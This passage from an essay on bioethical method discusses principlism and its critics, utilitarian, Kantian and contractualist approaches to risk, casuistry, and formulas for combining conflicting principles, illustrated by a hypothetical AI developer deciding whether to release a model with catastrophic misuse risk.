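Beauchamp and Childress come very close to accepting the first premise of the argument against them. In passages that Annoni quotes from their final edition, they say that they have not constructed a general ethical theory, and that it is unreasonable to expect more from the principles than "a classification scheme" until someone interprets and specifies them.

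They deny that the concession does much damage, because nobody applies the principles on their own. A doctor already has moral convictions, a professional code and the law, and she uses the principles to organise them. They also challenge their critics to produce a fixed ranking that would hold up across unpredictable cases, and doubt that anyone can. This is a good reply to someone who wants a ranking, but a weaker one to Gert, who offers a procedure instead. Annoni answers that they have explained where the content of the principles comes from but not why it has authority. A profession's code may simply reflect the profession's interests, and doctors can make it cohere with their other beliefs without correcting that bias.

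Beauchamp and Childress criticize Gert's account of beneficence. They argue that common morality requires some acts of helping and merely recommends others, and they point to Gert's own admission that a person must help a child who collapses in his arms. Annoni thinks this is unfair because Gert treats the case as a single, carefully limited exception. But the exception is still awkward for Gert. If rational people would accept a duty to prevent a death when it requires almost no sacrifice, it is hard to see why they would all refuse one when it requires a modest sacrifice.

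The disagreement matters less for doctors than it seems. Gert and his co-authors acknowledge that health workers' role gives them special duties to help. The four principles can therefore include positive duties if Beauchamp and Childress present them as principles for a profession. Annoni concludes that neither account is sufficient alone, because principlism lacks a standard of impartiality and Gert's general morality does not contain the particular duties of doctors.

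The ethicist Andrew Lustig defended principlism more directly. He granted that its dependence on Ross is a problem, since Ross relied on intuition to settle conflicts. But he denied that critics had shown the framework to be inadequate in theory or in practice, or that declining to choose a moral theory was a fatal flaw. He also judged Gert's system, the proposed replacement, to be seriously incomplete and unable to yield coherent conclusions about euthanasia and paternalism. The comparison is fair, but a defect in Gert's system would not supply the standard of impartiality that Beauchamp and Childress lack. Lustig's argument is therefore a better reason not to switch to Gert's system than to be satisfied with principlism.

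In 2020 Beauchamp and Childress answered a new set of critics in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, which had devoted an issue to their book's fortieth anniversary. *Response to Commentaries* (Beauchamp and Childress, 2020) addresses the critics' points by theme, including how to connect principles to cases, how to resolve conflicts, and whether different sets of principles and rules are compatible. Beauchamp and Childress also point out where they agree with the critics.

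### Absorbing the critics

They have often responded to criticism in this way. Arras, a friend of both men, compares them to the Borg, the *Star Trek* species that conquers other civilisations and incorporates their technology. A critic would publish what looked like a crippling objection, and they would welcome it, trim it and include it in the next edition.

Beauchamp and Childress changed their approach substantially. The first edition of their book had a chart in which theories justified principles, principles justified rules, and rules justified judgements about cases. Critics who favoured reasoning from cases objected that judgements about cases also shape principles, and Beauchamp and Childress came to embrace reflective equilibrium. They took the idea of specification from Richardson. They also began to appeal to common morality, which was already central to Gert's work; Arras dates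 this change to the third edition, in 1989, and Annoni to the fourth, in 1994. According to Spicer, Beauchamp said that rival methods seemed more like good friends than enemies. Gert instead drew "lines in the sand", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, between his approach and everyone else's.

Correcting mistakes is a strength, and the original chart was a mistake. A doctor who had taken a week-long course at Georgetown told Arras that the method was objective, "just like a science". Beauchamp and Childress lost nothing of value when they stopped encouraging that impression.

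A revision adds content only if it rules something out. The six conditions on balancing do, since they forbid infringements that weighing two principles alone might have allowed. Appealing to common morality rules out much less. Arras considers the norm against killing. Supporters of euthanasia can specify it with an exception for competent dying patients who ask to die. Opponents can keep the prohibition by arguing that a permissive policy would have bad consequences overall. Both positions start from the same norm, so appealing to it does not settle the disagreement.

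Absorbing its critics' ideas has therefore improved the framework's method but made the framework less distinctive. People who reason from cases and people who reason from principles can now both accept most of it, partly because it commits them to so little when they disagree. Arras thinks specification has not changed this. A person adds an exception to a principle because some other value seems important enough to justify it, so she has to compare the two values just as someone who balances them does. He thinks that without a higher principle for ordering values, people who specify may be "in the same boat" as people who balance.

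### Does principlism need a theory of the good?

Shea argues in *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) that principlists should say what is good for people, even if they have no complete theory of right and wrong. This is a more modest demand than Clouser and Gert's. His first reason is that nobody can specify beneficence or nonmaleficence without some view of what benefits and harms people, as the transfusion case illustrates. His second is that balancing also depends on such a view, because how strongly a principle binds in a given case depends on how important the goods and evils at stake are. Shea adds that Beauchamp and Childress already rely on debatable assumptions about goods and evils when they argue that one principle overrides another.

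The first part is convincing for patients who cannot speak for themselves. Doctors often say they will act in the best interests of a severely impaired newborn. Arras points out that "best interests" could mean several things. Someone who thinks life itself is good will want to prolong it. Someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter will consider how much the child is likely to suffer. Someone who cares about human flourishing and dignity might stop treatment even if the child is in no pain. The newborn has no values of her own to settle the matter, so the doctors and parents have to rely on some view of what is good for her.

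With a competent adult, the doctor can often avoid deciding what is good for the patient. Gillon let the Jehovah's Witness's own values determine what counted as a benefit to him, and Shea could reply that this is itself a theory of the good, on which people benefit from whatever they value most. But the doctor can honour the patient's refusal without believing that theory. She can think he is badly mistaken about his own good and still hold that the decision is his, just as she might respect a friend's decision to smoke.

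Even where people need a view of the good, they may not need a theory of it. The five harms in Gert's first group of rules (death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure) are a partial account of what is bad for people, and almost everyone can accept it. This account is enough to show that a surgeon who removes the wrong kidney has harmed the patient, but it does not tell the newborn's parents how much pain is worth enduring for how much life. A full theory of well-being might tell them, but philosophers disagree about well-being too. If principlists adopted one theory, they would lose the support of people who hold another, and broad support is the framework's main attraction.

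The second part of Shea's argument is less successful. Arras describes a proposal to test an anthrax vaccine on a couple of hundred healthy children. In an attack, officials would give the vaccine to thousands of children, but they had no data on whether it was safe or effective for them. The study would expose the children in it to more than minimal risk without benefiting them. A utilitarian could easily approve it. The theologian Paul Ramsey, who opposed any research that put children at risk for other people's benefit, would have rejected it however many lives it might save.

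The two could agree completely about what is good for children and about the size of every risk, and still disagree about the study. Ross and Moore could likewise agree exactly how much good would come of breaking a promise and still disagree about whether to break it. Shea could include fairness and keeping faith among the goods, but his theory of the good would then have to contain the judgements about right and wrong that it was supposed to do without. A committee deciding on the vaccine study needs to know what would harm the children and needs a view about when it may put some children at risk to protect others.

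## Would a single moral theory settle the conflicts?

If the vaccine committee had a principle for when it may put some people at risk to protect others, an AI developer could use the same principle in the release case. Supporters of unifying theories think such a principle exists and that people need it whenever their ordinary duties clash.

### The case for one basic principle

Sidgwick's clash between promises and rescues arises when someone who has promised to drive a friend to the airport sees a stranger drowning on the way. A rule that rescue always comes first would fail, because a signalman who has promised to watch the line should not abandon a crowded train to save one swimmer. Sidgwick thought people in such cases have to consider why the rules exist. If promises and rescues both matter because they promote well-being, people can compare how much well-being is at stake on each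 side. He also thought people already tend to reason this way when their rules don't settle a conflict.

This argument shows how useful a common source would be, but not that one exists. Ross meant his promise example to challenge this step. If it is wrong to break a promise for a slightly larger good, then promises matter partly for some reason other than the good they do.

Supporters also appeal to consistency. In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arras borrows an example from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. Doctors are expected to respect a competent adult's choices, even dangerous ones such as refusing a life-saving transfusion. Research review boards are much more paternalistic. They turn down studies they consider too risky and worry that payment will unduly influence poor volunteers. Someone who learned the two sets of rules separately might never notice the tension.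 But noticing it does not commit anyone to a single principle. A pluralist could defend the difference by pointing out that researchers, unlike doctors, often gain when a person accepts the risk.

The philosopher Brad Hooker defends rule-consequentialism, roughly the view that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected results. He uses reflective equilibrium, the pluralists' own method, to argue that his theory fits people's convictions about duties concerning promises and harm, and also explains what those duties have in common. The critic Alan Thomas thought it would be a surprising coincidence if all moral beliefs stemmed from one principle. Hooker agreed that it was surprising but still believed it was true.

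Brand-Ballard (2007), in *Why One Basic Principle?*, adds that a single principle has practical advantages when people must decide whether their basic duties support some further duty. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous flaw in its own model and must decide whether it has a duty to warn competitors whose models may share the flaw. A pluralist has to weigh beneficence against promises to investors and perhaps other duties. Hooker needs to ask only whether general acceptance of a rule requiring such warnings would have good results. But a simpler question helps only if people can answer it more reliably, and this one is hard. The rule might get flaws fixed sooner, or it might discourage developers from looking for flaws that they would then have to disclose.

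### The release case as a sum

Expected-value utilitarianism ranks options by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose general release would save 10,000 patients but add a 1 in 50,000 chance of an attack that kills a billion people. A billion divided by 50,000 is 20,000 expected deaths, so the developer should withhold the model. If the chance is 1 in 200,000, expected deaths fall to 5,000 and general release is better than no release.

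The verdict changes at a risk of 1 in 100,000, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack that precisely, so two careful utilitarians could easily reach opposite verdicts. Vetting might make the answer less sensitive to the estimate. If vetted release still saved 6,000 of the 10,000 lives and cut the risk to a tenth, it would save a net 4,000 lives at the higher risk estimate and 5,500 at the lower one, more than either alternative in both cases. The theory is most useful here, because the developer can use it to work out which numbers matter.

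Decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) calculates that a model with a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people would kill 8,000 on average. He gives that figure serious weight but, because of the disagreement, does not treat it as decisive. Someone who always multiplies this way can end up basing decisions on remote possibilities, as in Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward is worth any earthly sacrifice.

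Counting future people makes the problem worse. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. If one attack in a thousand led to human extinction, the expected loss from general release would be 50 million future lives even at the lower risk, and the 10,000 patients would hardly affect the result. Utilitarians disagree about whether failing to bring people into existence counts as such a loss, and this calculation can't resolve that disagreement.

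One could instead set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept at most a 2% chance that continued AI development causes human extinction. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. After 35 releases, each with a 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

### Consent to risk

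A Kantian may object to adding up the lives lost and saved. The people an attack would kill never agreed to the risk, and the recovery of strangers from an illness does not compensate them. If the developer needs the actual consent of everyone it puts at risk, it must not release the model at either level of risk. Vetting does not help, because the public would still bear some of the danger. The patients who die without the model have not consented to that either, but the developer did not make them ill.

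Almost nothing would satisfy this requirement. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who pointed out that if everyone has a veto over engineering projects, a single objector can stop any project that affects the public. Without a veto, people cannot opt out, so Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent. Häggström would look instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. But a majority would then consent on behalf of a minority, and the Kantian would have to explain why that is enough.

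Kant's own tests do not clearly forbid release. The developer would not be using the victims of an attack as a means, since its plan would work just as well if those people did not exist. Whether everyone could will the developer's principle depends on its wording. "Release any model that will probably save lives" would be disastrous if every developer followed it. "Release a model when its benefits clearly exceed its risks" might be acceptable, but it requires the weighing that the Kantian wanted to avoid.

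### Complaints before and after

Scanlon's contractualism also protects individuals from being outweighed by the combined interests of many others. A person can object to a principle only on the basis of what it does to her, so no number of people with headaches can outweigh one person facing death. This idea is harder to apply when nobody knows who the victims will be. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) sets out the two main versions. On the ex ante version, people judge a principle by their prospects before the outcome is known, so each person discounts a possible harm by how unlikely it is. On the ex post version, they judge it by how their lives turn out, so a victim can object to the full harm.

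Johann Frick defended the ex ante version in 2015 with an example that Rüger (2018) quantifies in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one leg in each. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full recovery and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. If a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for every child, so ex ante nobody objects to it. But about 1,000 children will die, and ex post each of them has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg would have. The ex post version therefore rules out the riskier vaccine, which seems wrong because the gamble is in every child's interest.

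Other cases favour the ex post version. Suikkanen takes one from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, in which 100 labourers are about to work in a field that contains a hidden mine. The only person who can remove it will catch pneumonia if she does. Otherwise, the mine is certain to injure one labourer, and the injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each labourer has only a 1% chance of being injured, so on the ex ante version each one's complaint is a tenth as strong as hers, and she may leave the mine where it is. Moreau replies that somebody is certain to suffer the whole injury, and that not knowing who makes no moral difference.

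In the release case, the ex ante verdict depends on who is already ill. Suppose that anyone in a world of eight billion might catch the disease. Each person then has a 1 in 800,000 chance of being saved by general release. At the higher risk, her chance of dying in an attack is 1 in 400,000, so she should object to release. At the lower risk, it is 1 in 1.6 million, so she should favour release. The utilitarian reached the same verdicts.

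Now suppose that the disease affects only 100,000 people, who already have it, and that the model would save one in ten of them. If the developer withholds the model, each patient loses a 1 in 10 chance of survival, which is 40,000 times any bystander's chance of dying in an attack at the higher risk. Contractualists do not add complaints together, so they would favor release, even though expected deaths are still twice the number of lives saved. By this reasoning, release would stay acceptable until the chance of an attack reached about 40%, at which point the expected death toll would be 400 million.

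That is very hard to believe. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, found a similar weakness. On either version, future people typically have only extremely weak claims to have others reduce catastrophic risks for them. Frick can avoid the conclusion because he treats contractualism as an account of one kind of consideration that makes acts right, which leaves room for others. But then contractualism is no longer a unifying theory, and someone has to weigh justifiability to each person against the number of deaths.

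Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante verdict can depend on whether the decision-maker knows who the victim is. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either kill the one hostage whose box is made of ordinary glass or leave the other 25 with a minor disfigurement, which reduces the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, her complaint is by far the strongest and she should live. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected value is slightly higher with the killing (9.62) than with the disfigurements (9.52), so the ex ante contractualist must allow the killing. In the release case, likewise, a test that revealed who would fall ill could turn a decision to withhold into a decision to release, without changing how many people live or die.

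The ex post version has to settle how to count harms that will probably happen to nobody. Without the model, around 10,000 patients will almost certainly die, and they have the strongest possible complaint. There will almost certainly be no attack victims. Moreau's argument gives full weight to a harm that is bound to strike someone, which favours the patients and supports release at either level of risk. If every possible victim counts in full instead, the complaints on both sides are equally strong, because each person stands to die. Scanlon's original way of breaking such ties, which gives weight to the additional people on one side, would then favour the billion over the 10,000, however unlikely the attack.

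The table compares the verdicts when the choice is between general release and no release.

| Theory | Attack risk 1 in 50,000 | Attack risk 1 in 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-value utilitarianism, present people only | Withhold | Release |
| Kantian ethics, with actual consent | Withhold | Withhold |
| Ex ante contractualism, anyone may fall ill | Withhold | Release |
| Ex ante contractualism, patients already ill | Release | Release |
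| Ex post contractualism, only harms bound to strike someone | Release | Release |
| Ex post contractualism, every possible victim, ties broken by numbers | Withhold | Withhold |

Contractualists acknowledge a problem with risk. Aaron James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents it as a dilemma: the ex post version makes most public policy hard to justify, and it is unclear how the ex ante version differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011), concludes that societies can regulate everyday risks only by taking into account how many people are affected. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they had to live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting harms by objective risk rather than by the risk as it appears to someone with limited information.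 Rüger doubts that such objective probabilities exist. Anyone who wants to use contractualism to decide about a release must first take a side in this dispute.

### Where theories stop helping

Doctors who wanted to use a unifying theory would have to wait for philosophers to agree on one. The philosopher James Rachels was cautiously hopeful that they eventually would, partly because almost every serious moral theory condemns slavery. But people don't need a theory to know that slavery is wrong, and the theories disagree on the questions people want them to answer, such as assisted suicide and genetic enhancement.

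People who accept the same family of moral theories can still disagree. An act utilitarian assesses a particular release, while a rule utilitarian assesses a rule about releases that every developer could follow. If one release is fairly safe but 50 similar releases together would not be, the two utilitarians may disagree about what to do. Followers of Rawls also disagree about what a just society should equalise.

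A unifying theory may still be true, and a developer convinced of utilitarianism might be right. But many well-informed people reject utilitarianism, so the developer would need some reason to trust its own judgement over theirs, especially when they would bear the risk. The developer could instead divide its confidence among several theories, but it would then need a way to combine them.

A theory can also settle a conflict by overriding a conviction that is more secure than the theory. Peter Singer's utilitarianism implies that people should keep giving to the distant poor until giving more would harm them as much as it helped others. Most people think they may first spend a lot on a decent nursing home for their parents. Some utilitarians reply that everyone does better if people may favour their relatives. Arras compares such replies to the epicycles that astronomers added to Ptolemy's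 system to keep the Earth at its centre. The comparison is a little harsh, since societies probably do work better when families look after their own, but this is an odd explanation of why someone should care for her mother.

Norman Daniels spent decades developing a theory of fair access to health care from Rawls's ideas about equal opportunity. At first he hoped it would guide decisions about rationing, but he later acknowledged that philosophical theory was too coarse for this and that fair political deliberation had to supplement it.

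A utilitarian could reply that her theory always has an answer, because some rationing policy always has the best expected results even if nobody can identify it. That is a fair defence of utilitarianism as a standard, but it does not help a hospital that needs a procedure, or a developer that has settled on vetted release and must decide whether to approve a small laboratory whose staff share one password. People who propose new general theories seem to accept the need for something between the theory and particular decisions. The chapter *outline of the dual value theory* presents a theory meant for every area of life, but still turns the theory's fundamental values into mid-level principles.

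### Deciding without principles

If theory helps so little, perhaps people should start from cases. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, the philosopher on the Belmont staff, revived casuistry, an old method of reasoning from particular cases. A casuist lists the facts of the new case and compares them with paradigm cases, in which almost everyone agrees about what was right or wrong. The Tuskegee study is a paradigm case in research ethics. The further a new case is from the paradigm, the less confident the casuist should be.

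Toulmin saw members of the Belmont commission agree about research on prisoners and children even though they would never have agreed on their deepest reasons. He concluded that principles do not justify decisions but only remind people of what mattered in earlier ones.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, goes further and rejects Ross's claim that a lie always counts against an act, even when a weightier duty justifies it. Suppose someone hiding Jews lies to the Nazis at the door. Ross would say her act is right because the lives she saves vastly outweigh the lie, while Dancy would say the fact that she lied may count in the act's favour.

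Both views lead to the right answer about the lie, so Arras sees little practical gain in Dancy's. Dancy's view may also make moral judgments harder to check, because a person who can say only that the facts "added up" a certain way gives others nothing to examine. A developer could use that explanation to defend releasing its own model and then to condemn a competitor for releasing a similar one. If it had to name the feature that made its own release acceptable, people could check whether the competitor's model shared it.

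Casuistry has a related problem. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, and the cases themselves do not show which similarities matter. Häggström compares releasing an advanced model to a taxi driver's plan to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing all four people in the car. He admits that the risk of releasing a model is unknown, that far more is at stake on both sides, and that the driver at least asks his passengers, but he thinks all these differences favour even greater restraint. Someone else could compare the release to a vaccination programme that saves many children and kills a few, and argue that the model's larger benefits favour going ahead. Choosing between these comparisons requires principles, written down or not, about how to weigh large benefits against large risks and whether it matters that the people at risk are not the ones who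 benefit.

Jonsen came to accept this. He defined a paradigm as a case where a principle applies especially clearly, and he disagreed with Toulmin about whether principles can justify decisions.

Brand-Ballard thinks this debate puts pluralists in an awkward position. They tell particularists that general principles have advantages, but a supporter of one basic principle can similarly argue that if people need principles to compare cases, they also need a further principle to compare principles. The pluralist's best answer is that the two needs differ, because people with several principles know which facts about a release are relevant, even if they may still disagree about their weight, whereas people with no principles can't tell what is relevant at all. A further principle would help settle disagreements about weight only if it were more credible than the judgements it replaced, and the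 trouble contractualists have had with risk suggests that such a principle is hard to find.

### Smaller theories

Arras recommends a "theory modest" bioethics, which would leave grand theories to academic discussion and develop limited ones about particular concepts, such as coercion, exploitation and informed consent. Daniels's work on health care can be useful here, because someone who rejects the rest of Rawls's theory can still accept a robust principle of equal opportunity. The method is similar to specification but more ambitious. A theory of exploitation should explain what is wrong with exploiting people, so that critics of a drug trial in a poor country cannot condemn it just by calling it exploitative.

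An AI developer could use a modest theory of imposed risk, such as one on which a risk is easier to justify when the people who bear it also stand to benefit, when they had some say in the decision, and when the developer has taken every reasonable precaution. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a contractualist could all accept most of this, each for different reasons. The theory would support vetting and public consultation, and it would count against a release that put the whole world at risk to help patients in a few rich countries.

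But a modest theory of risk and a modest theory of fairness can conflict over how strict the vetting should be, and neither determines how many small laboratories the developer should turn away to make an attack slightly less likely.

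## Can conflicting principles be combined by a formula?

A developer could try to settle such conflicts by scoring each option on each principle and combining the scores with a rule chosen in advance, instead of balancing the principles by judgement each time. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Option | Benefit | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 9 | 2 | 6 |
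| Vetted release | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| No release | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The benefit scores reflect how many patients each option would help. The safety scores cover every kind of attack, including those that use stolen copies or competitors' models. Vetted release is rated slightly safer than no release because approved laboratories could use the model to develop vaccines and other defences.

The fairness scores rest on a condition of Hansson's, which *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) includes in a list of tests for acceptable risk. Hansson thinks people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Vetted release does worst on this test, because it exposes everyone to some risk while only the approved institutions and their patients get much in return. General release exposes people to more risk, but anyone can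 use the model. Withholding the model imposes almost no new risk, but it loses two points because patients miss out on help.

### Weighted sums

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If benefit has a weight of 0.5, safety 0.3 and fairness 0.2, general release gets 4.5 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 6.3.

| Weights (benefit, safety, fairness) | General release | Vetted release | No release |
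|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | **6.3** | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 4.9 | **5.9** | 4.6 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 4.7 | 4.9 | **6.4** |

Any of the three options can win, depending on the weights, so people who disagreed about what to do will now disagree about the weights. But the sum helps them find out how much they disagree. If fairness keeps its weight of 0.2, general release beats vetted release only when benefit has a weight above 0.425. Two managers who would give benefit weights of 0.3 and 0.4 don't need to settle that difference, because they both favour vetted release.

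In a weighted sum, a point on one principle is always worth a fixed number of points on another. Under the second set of weights, three points of safety are worth five points of benefit. Nobody can judge whether that is reasonable without knowing what a point stands for. If the developer scored benefit out of 100 but forgot to change the weights, general release would also win under the second set, by 29.2 to 22.1. A fixed rate is also doubtful because most people would give up more to stop safety falling from 2 to 1 than from 9 to 8.

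### Priority orders and minimum scores

A strict priority order avoids exchange rates between principles. The developer compares the options on the most important principle and uses the next one only to break ties. The developer would choose vetted release if safety came first, general release if benefit did, and no release if fairness did. This method only requires ranking the options on each principle, not judging how much safer one option is than another.

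The drawback is that even the smallest difference on the first principle outweighs any difference on the rest. Suppose the safety team lowers its score for vetted release from 7 to 5.9. A developer that puts safety first must now withhold the model, giving up six points of benefit for a tenth of a point of safety. If the scores are at all precise, ties will be rare and the lower principles will hardly ever count. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, consider such priorities highly implausible for many concepts that combine several factors, though philosophers have defended them for a few.

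The developer could instead require a minimum safety score of 5, much as some companies use capability thresholds. This rules out general release but leaves vetted release and no release, so the developer needs a second rule to choose between them. The developer would choose vetted release if that rule favored the option with more benefit, and no release if it favored the fairer one.

A minimum works only if people can say what is safe enough without first asking what they would gain by accepting less, and if some option meets it. Here a minimum of 8 would rule out every option, including withholding the model, because withholding it does not stop attacks with other companies' models. But the minimum need not be precise, since any level above 2 and no higher than 6 excludes only general release.

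### Voting among the principles

The scores may look more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. Suppose the developer trusts only the rankings behind them:

- Benefit: general release, vetted release, no release.
- Safety: vetted release, no release, general release.
- Fairness: no release, general release, vetted release.

The developer might then compare the options in pairs and let a majority of the three principles decide each comparison. General release beats vetted release on benefit and fairness, vetted release beats not releasing on benefit and safety, and not releasing beats general release on safety and fairness. Each option loses to another, so none is best.

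The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It gives a lot of power to whoever sets the agenda. If a committee first compares general release with vetted release and then compares the winner with no release, it will withhold the model. If it first compares vetted release with no release and then compares the winner with general release, it will release the model to everyone.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. He was writing about people's preferences, but the mathematics is the same for principles. When there are more than two options, no rule for combining each principle's ranking into one overall ranking can meet all five conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014).

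| Condition | What it requires of the rule | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | It works whatever rankings the principles give | Majority voting, used only where it cannot produce a cycle |
| Ordering | It always ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties | Majority voting |
| Weak Pareto | If every principle ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking | Always ranking no release first |
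| Non-dictatorship | No single principle gets its way whenever it ranks one option above another | A strict priority order |
| Independence | How two options compare overall depends only on how the principles rank those two | Awarding points for places |

The Borda count, which awards points for places, violates the independence condition. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, all the options in the release case get six. A fourth option might be to release the model to anyone who pays a high fee, with first place now earning four points. If the new option comes third for benefit, third for safety and last for fairness, vetted release gets nine points and general release gets eight. If the developer then decides that charging a fee is fairer than vetting, the two tie on eight, although the order of vetted and general release is unchanged under every principle.

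Rejecting this condition is less drastic than it sounds. The political scientist Gerry Mackie points out that "irrelevant" alternatives may be relevant in the ordinary sense. In the 2000 US presidential election, the condition would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to decide whether they preferred Al Gore or George W. Bush as a group, even though Nader was on the ballot.

### Ways round the theorem

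Arrow's rules receive only rankings, so one way to avoid his impossibility result is to use more information. A weighted sum can meet his other conditions because it uses how much better one option is than another. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring each principle separately is not enough, because the measurements must also be comparable. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply this result to words such as "healthy", which combine several factors. They think the two most attractive ways to avoid the impossibility are to use comparable magnitudes or to accept that the overall ranking may have gaps or cycles. But comparability does not determine the weights, and they note that infinitely many sets of weights meet the conditions.

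Hedden and Nebel doubt that people can compare magnitudes across very different values, such as how much someone knows and how much pleasure she feels. The values may even be measured on different types of scale. A developer can count patients saved and say that one option saves twice as many as another, but it may only be able to rank options by fairness. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved an impossibility theorem for such mixtures. Under conditions similar to Arrow's, the rule depends on only one group of factors, and the others don't even break ties.

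Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem treats two kinds of change alike. If every benefit score doubles, the model may be saving twice as many patients, or the developer may have started counting in smaller units. A sensible rule should ignore a change of units but may well respond to a real doubling of the patients saved. This reply removes one reason for thinking that no good formula exists, but it does not supply a formula. Hedden and Nebel suspect that no single method suits every case.

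The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that Arrow's theorem does not apply to moral values. A voting system must handle any set of preferences because voters can change their minds. But the features of the options fix how a moral criterion ranks them, so a rule for combining moral values does not have to handle every conceivable set of rankings.

Hedden and Nebel answer that people who choose a rule may not yet know how the options rank. A developer might discover, for instance, that its vetting is much easier to evade than it thought. They add that impossibility results also exist for a single fixed set of rankings, given some further assumptions. Hurley may be right that the developer does not need a rule for all possible rankings, but in the release case majority voting fails even for the three rankings the developer actually has, because they produce a cycle.

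Some sets of rankings never cause this problem. Suppose people can arrange the options along a line so that, on each principle, one option is best and the others get worse the farther they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting among an odd number of voters then always yields a ranking. In the release case, the natural order is general release, vetted release, no release. Benefit and safety fit this pattern, but fairness does not, because the middle option, vetted release, is the least fair.

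The developer may be able to end the cycle by improving one of the options, even though a better voting rule could not end it. If the developer gave small laboratories in poor countries free help with vetting, the fairness score of vetted release might rise from 3 to 7. Vetted release would then beat general release on safety and fairness, and it would beat no release on benefit and safety.

The remaining alternative is to accept an incomplete ranking. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz argue that one thing is better overall if it is better in one respect and at least as good in every other. This test is enough to reject release for a fee when it does worse than vetted release on all three principles. But a developer using only this test could not rank any two of the original options, because each beats every other on at least one principle.

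### When neither option is better

*Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) describes incommensurable options as ones that "lack a common measure". Philosophers often use the word more narrowly, for two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone is choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly higher legal salary would make law the better choice. A slightly higher salary does not seem to make it better, so the careers are not equally good.

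A manager could react the same way to a choice between general and vetted release. She thinks neither is better, and learning that general release would save one more patient does not change her mind. A weighted sum cannot represent her view, because it gives every option a number, so if two options tie, the smallest improvement to one makes it the better option.

Ruth Chang argues that such options can still be comparable, because they may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be equally creative. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from the bad one up to Michelangelo. Chang thinks no small step in the series could make comparison with Mozart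 impossible.

Other philosophers, including John Broome, think these cases involve only vagueness. On their view, one career may well be better, or the two may be equal, but the word "better" is too imprecise to determine which. This could happen with the release scores. Suppose fairness has a weight of 0.2, benefit can reasonably have any weight from 0.3 to 0.5, and safety has the rest. General release scores higher with some of these weights and vetted release with others, so it is indeterminate which is better. But both score higher than no release with all of them. So people who can agree only on a range of weights may still be able to rule out an option.

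If two options are incommensurable, Raz thinks a person may choose either, because neither is worse than the other. One objection is that a series of such choices can leave people worse off. A developer could replace vetted release with a slightly worse version of general release, and later replace that with a slightly worse version of vetted release. Each switch looks permissible, but the final policy is worse than the first. Chang answers that people can commit themselves to one of two options that are on a par, which gives them a new reason to stick to it. This works well for careers but is less convincing for a company whose choice puts strangers at risk, because the strangers have made no such commitment.

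### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Philosophers have also proposed formulas for people who cannot decide between whole moral theories. The best-known method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. To calculate the expected value, one multiplies the choiceworthiness that each theory gives an option by one's confidence in that theory, then adds up the results. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord developed the method in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

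Van de Poel gives the example of a government considering a lockdown during a pandemic. The government's hypothetical confidence is 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a theory that gives priority to the most vulnerable, and 0.2 in a libertarian theory.

| Option | Utilitarian (0.3) | Priority to the vulnerable (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
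| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | **31** |

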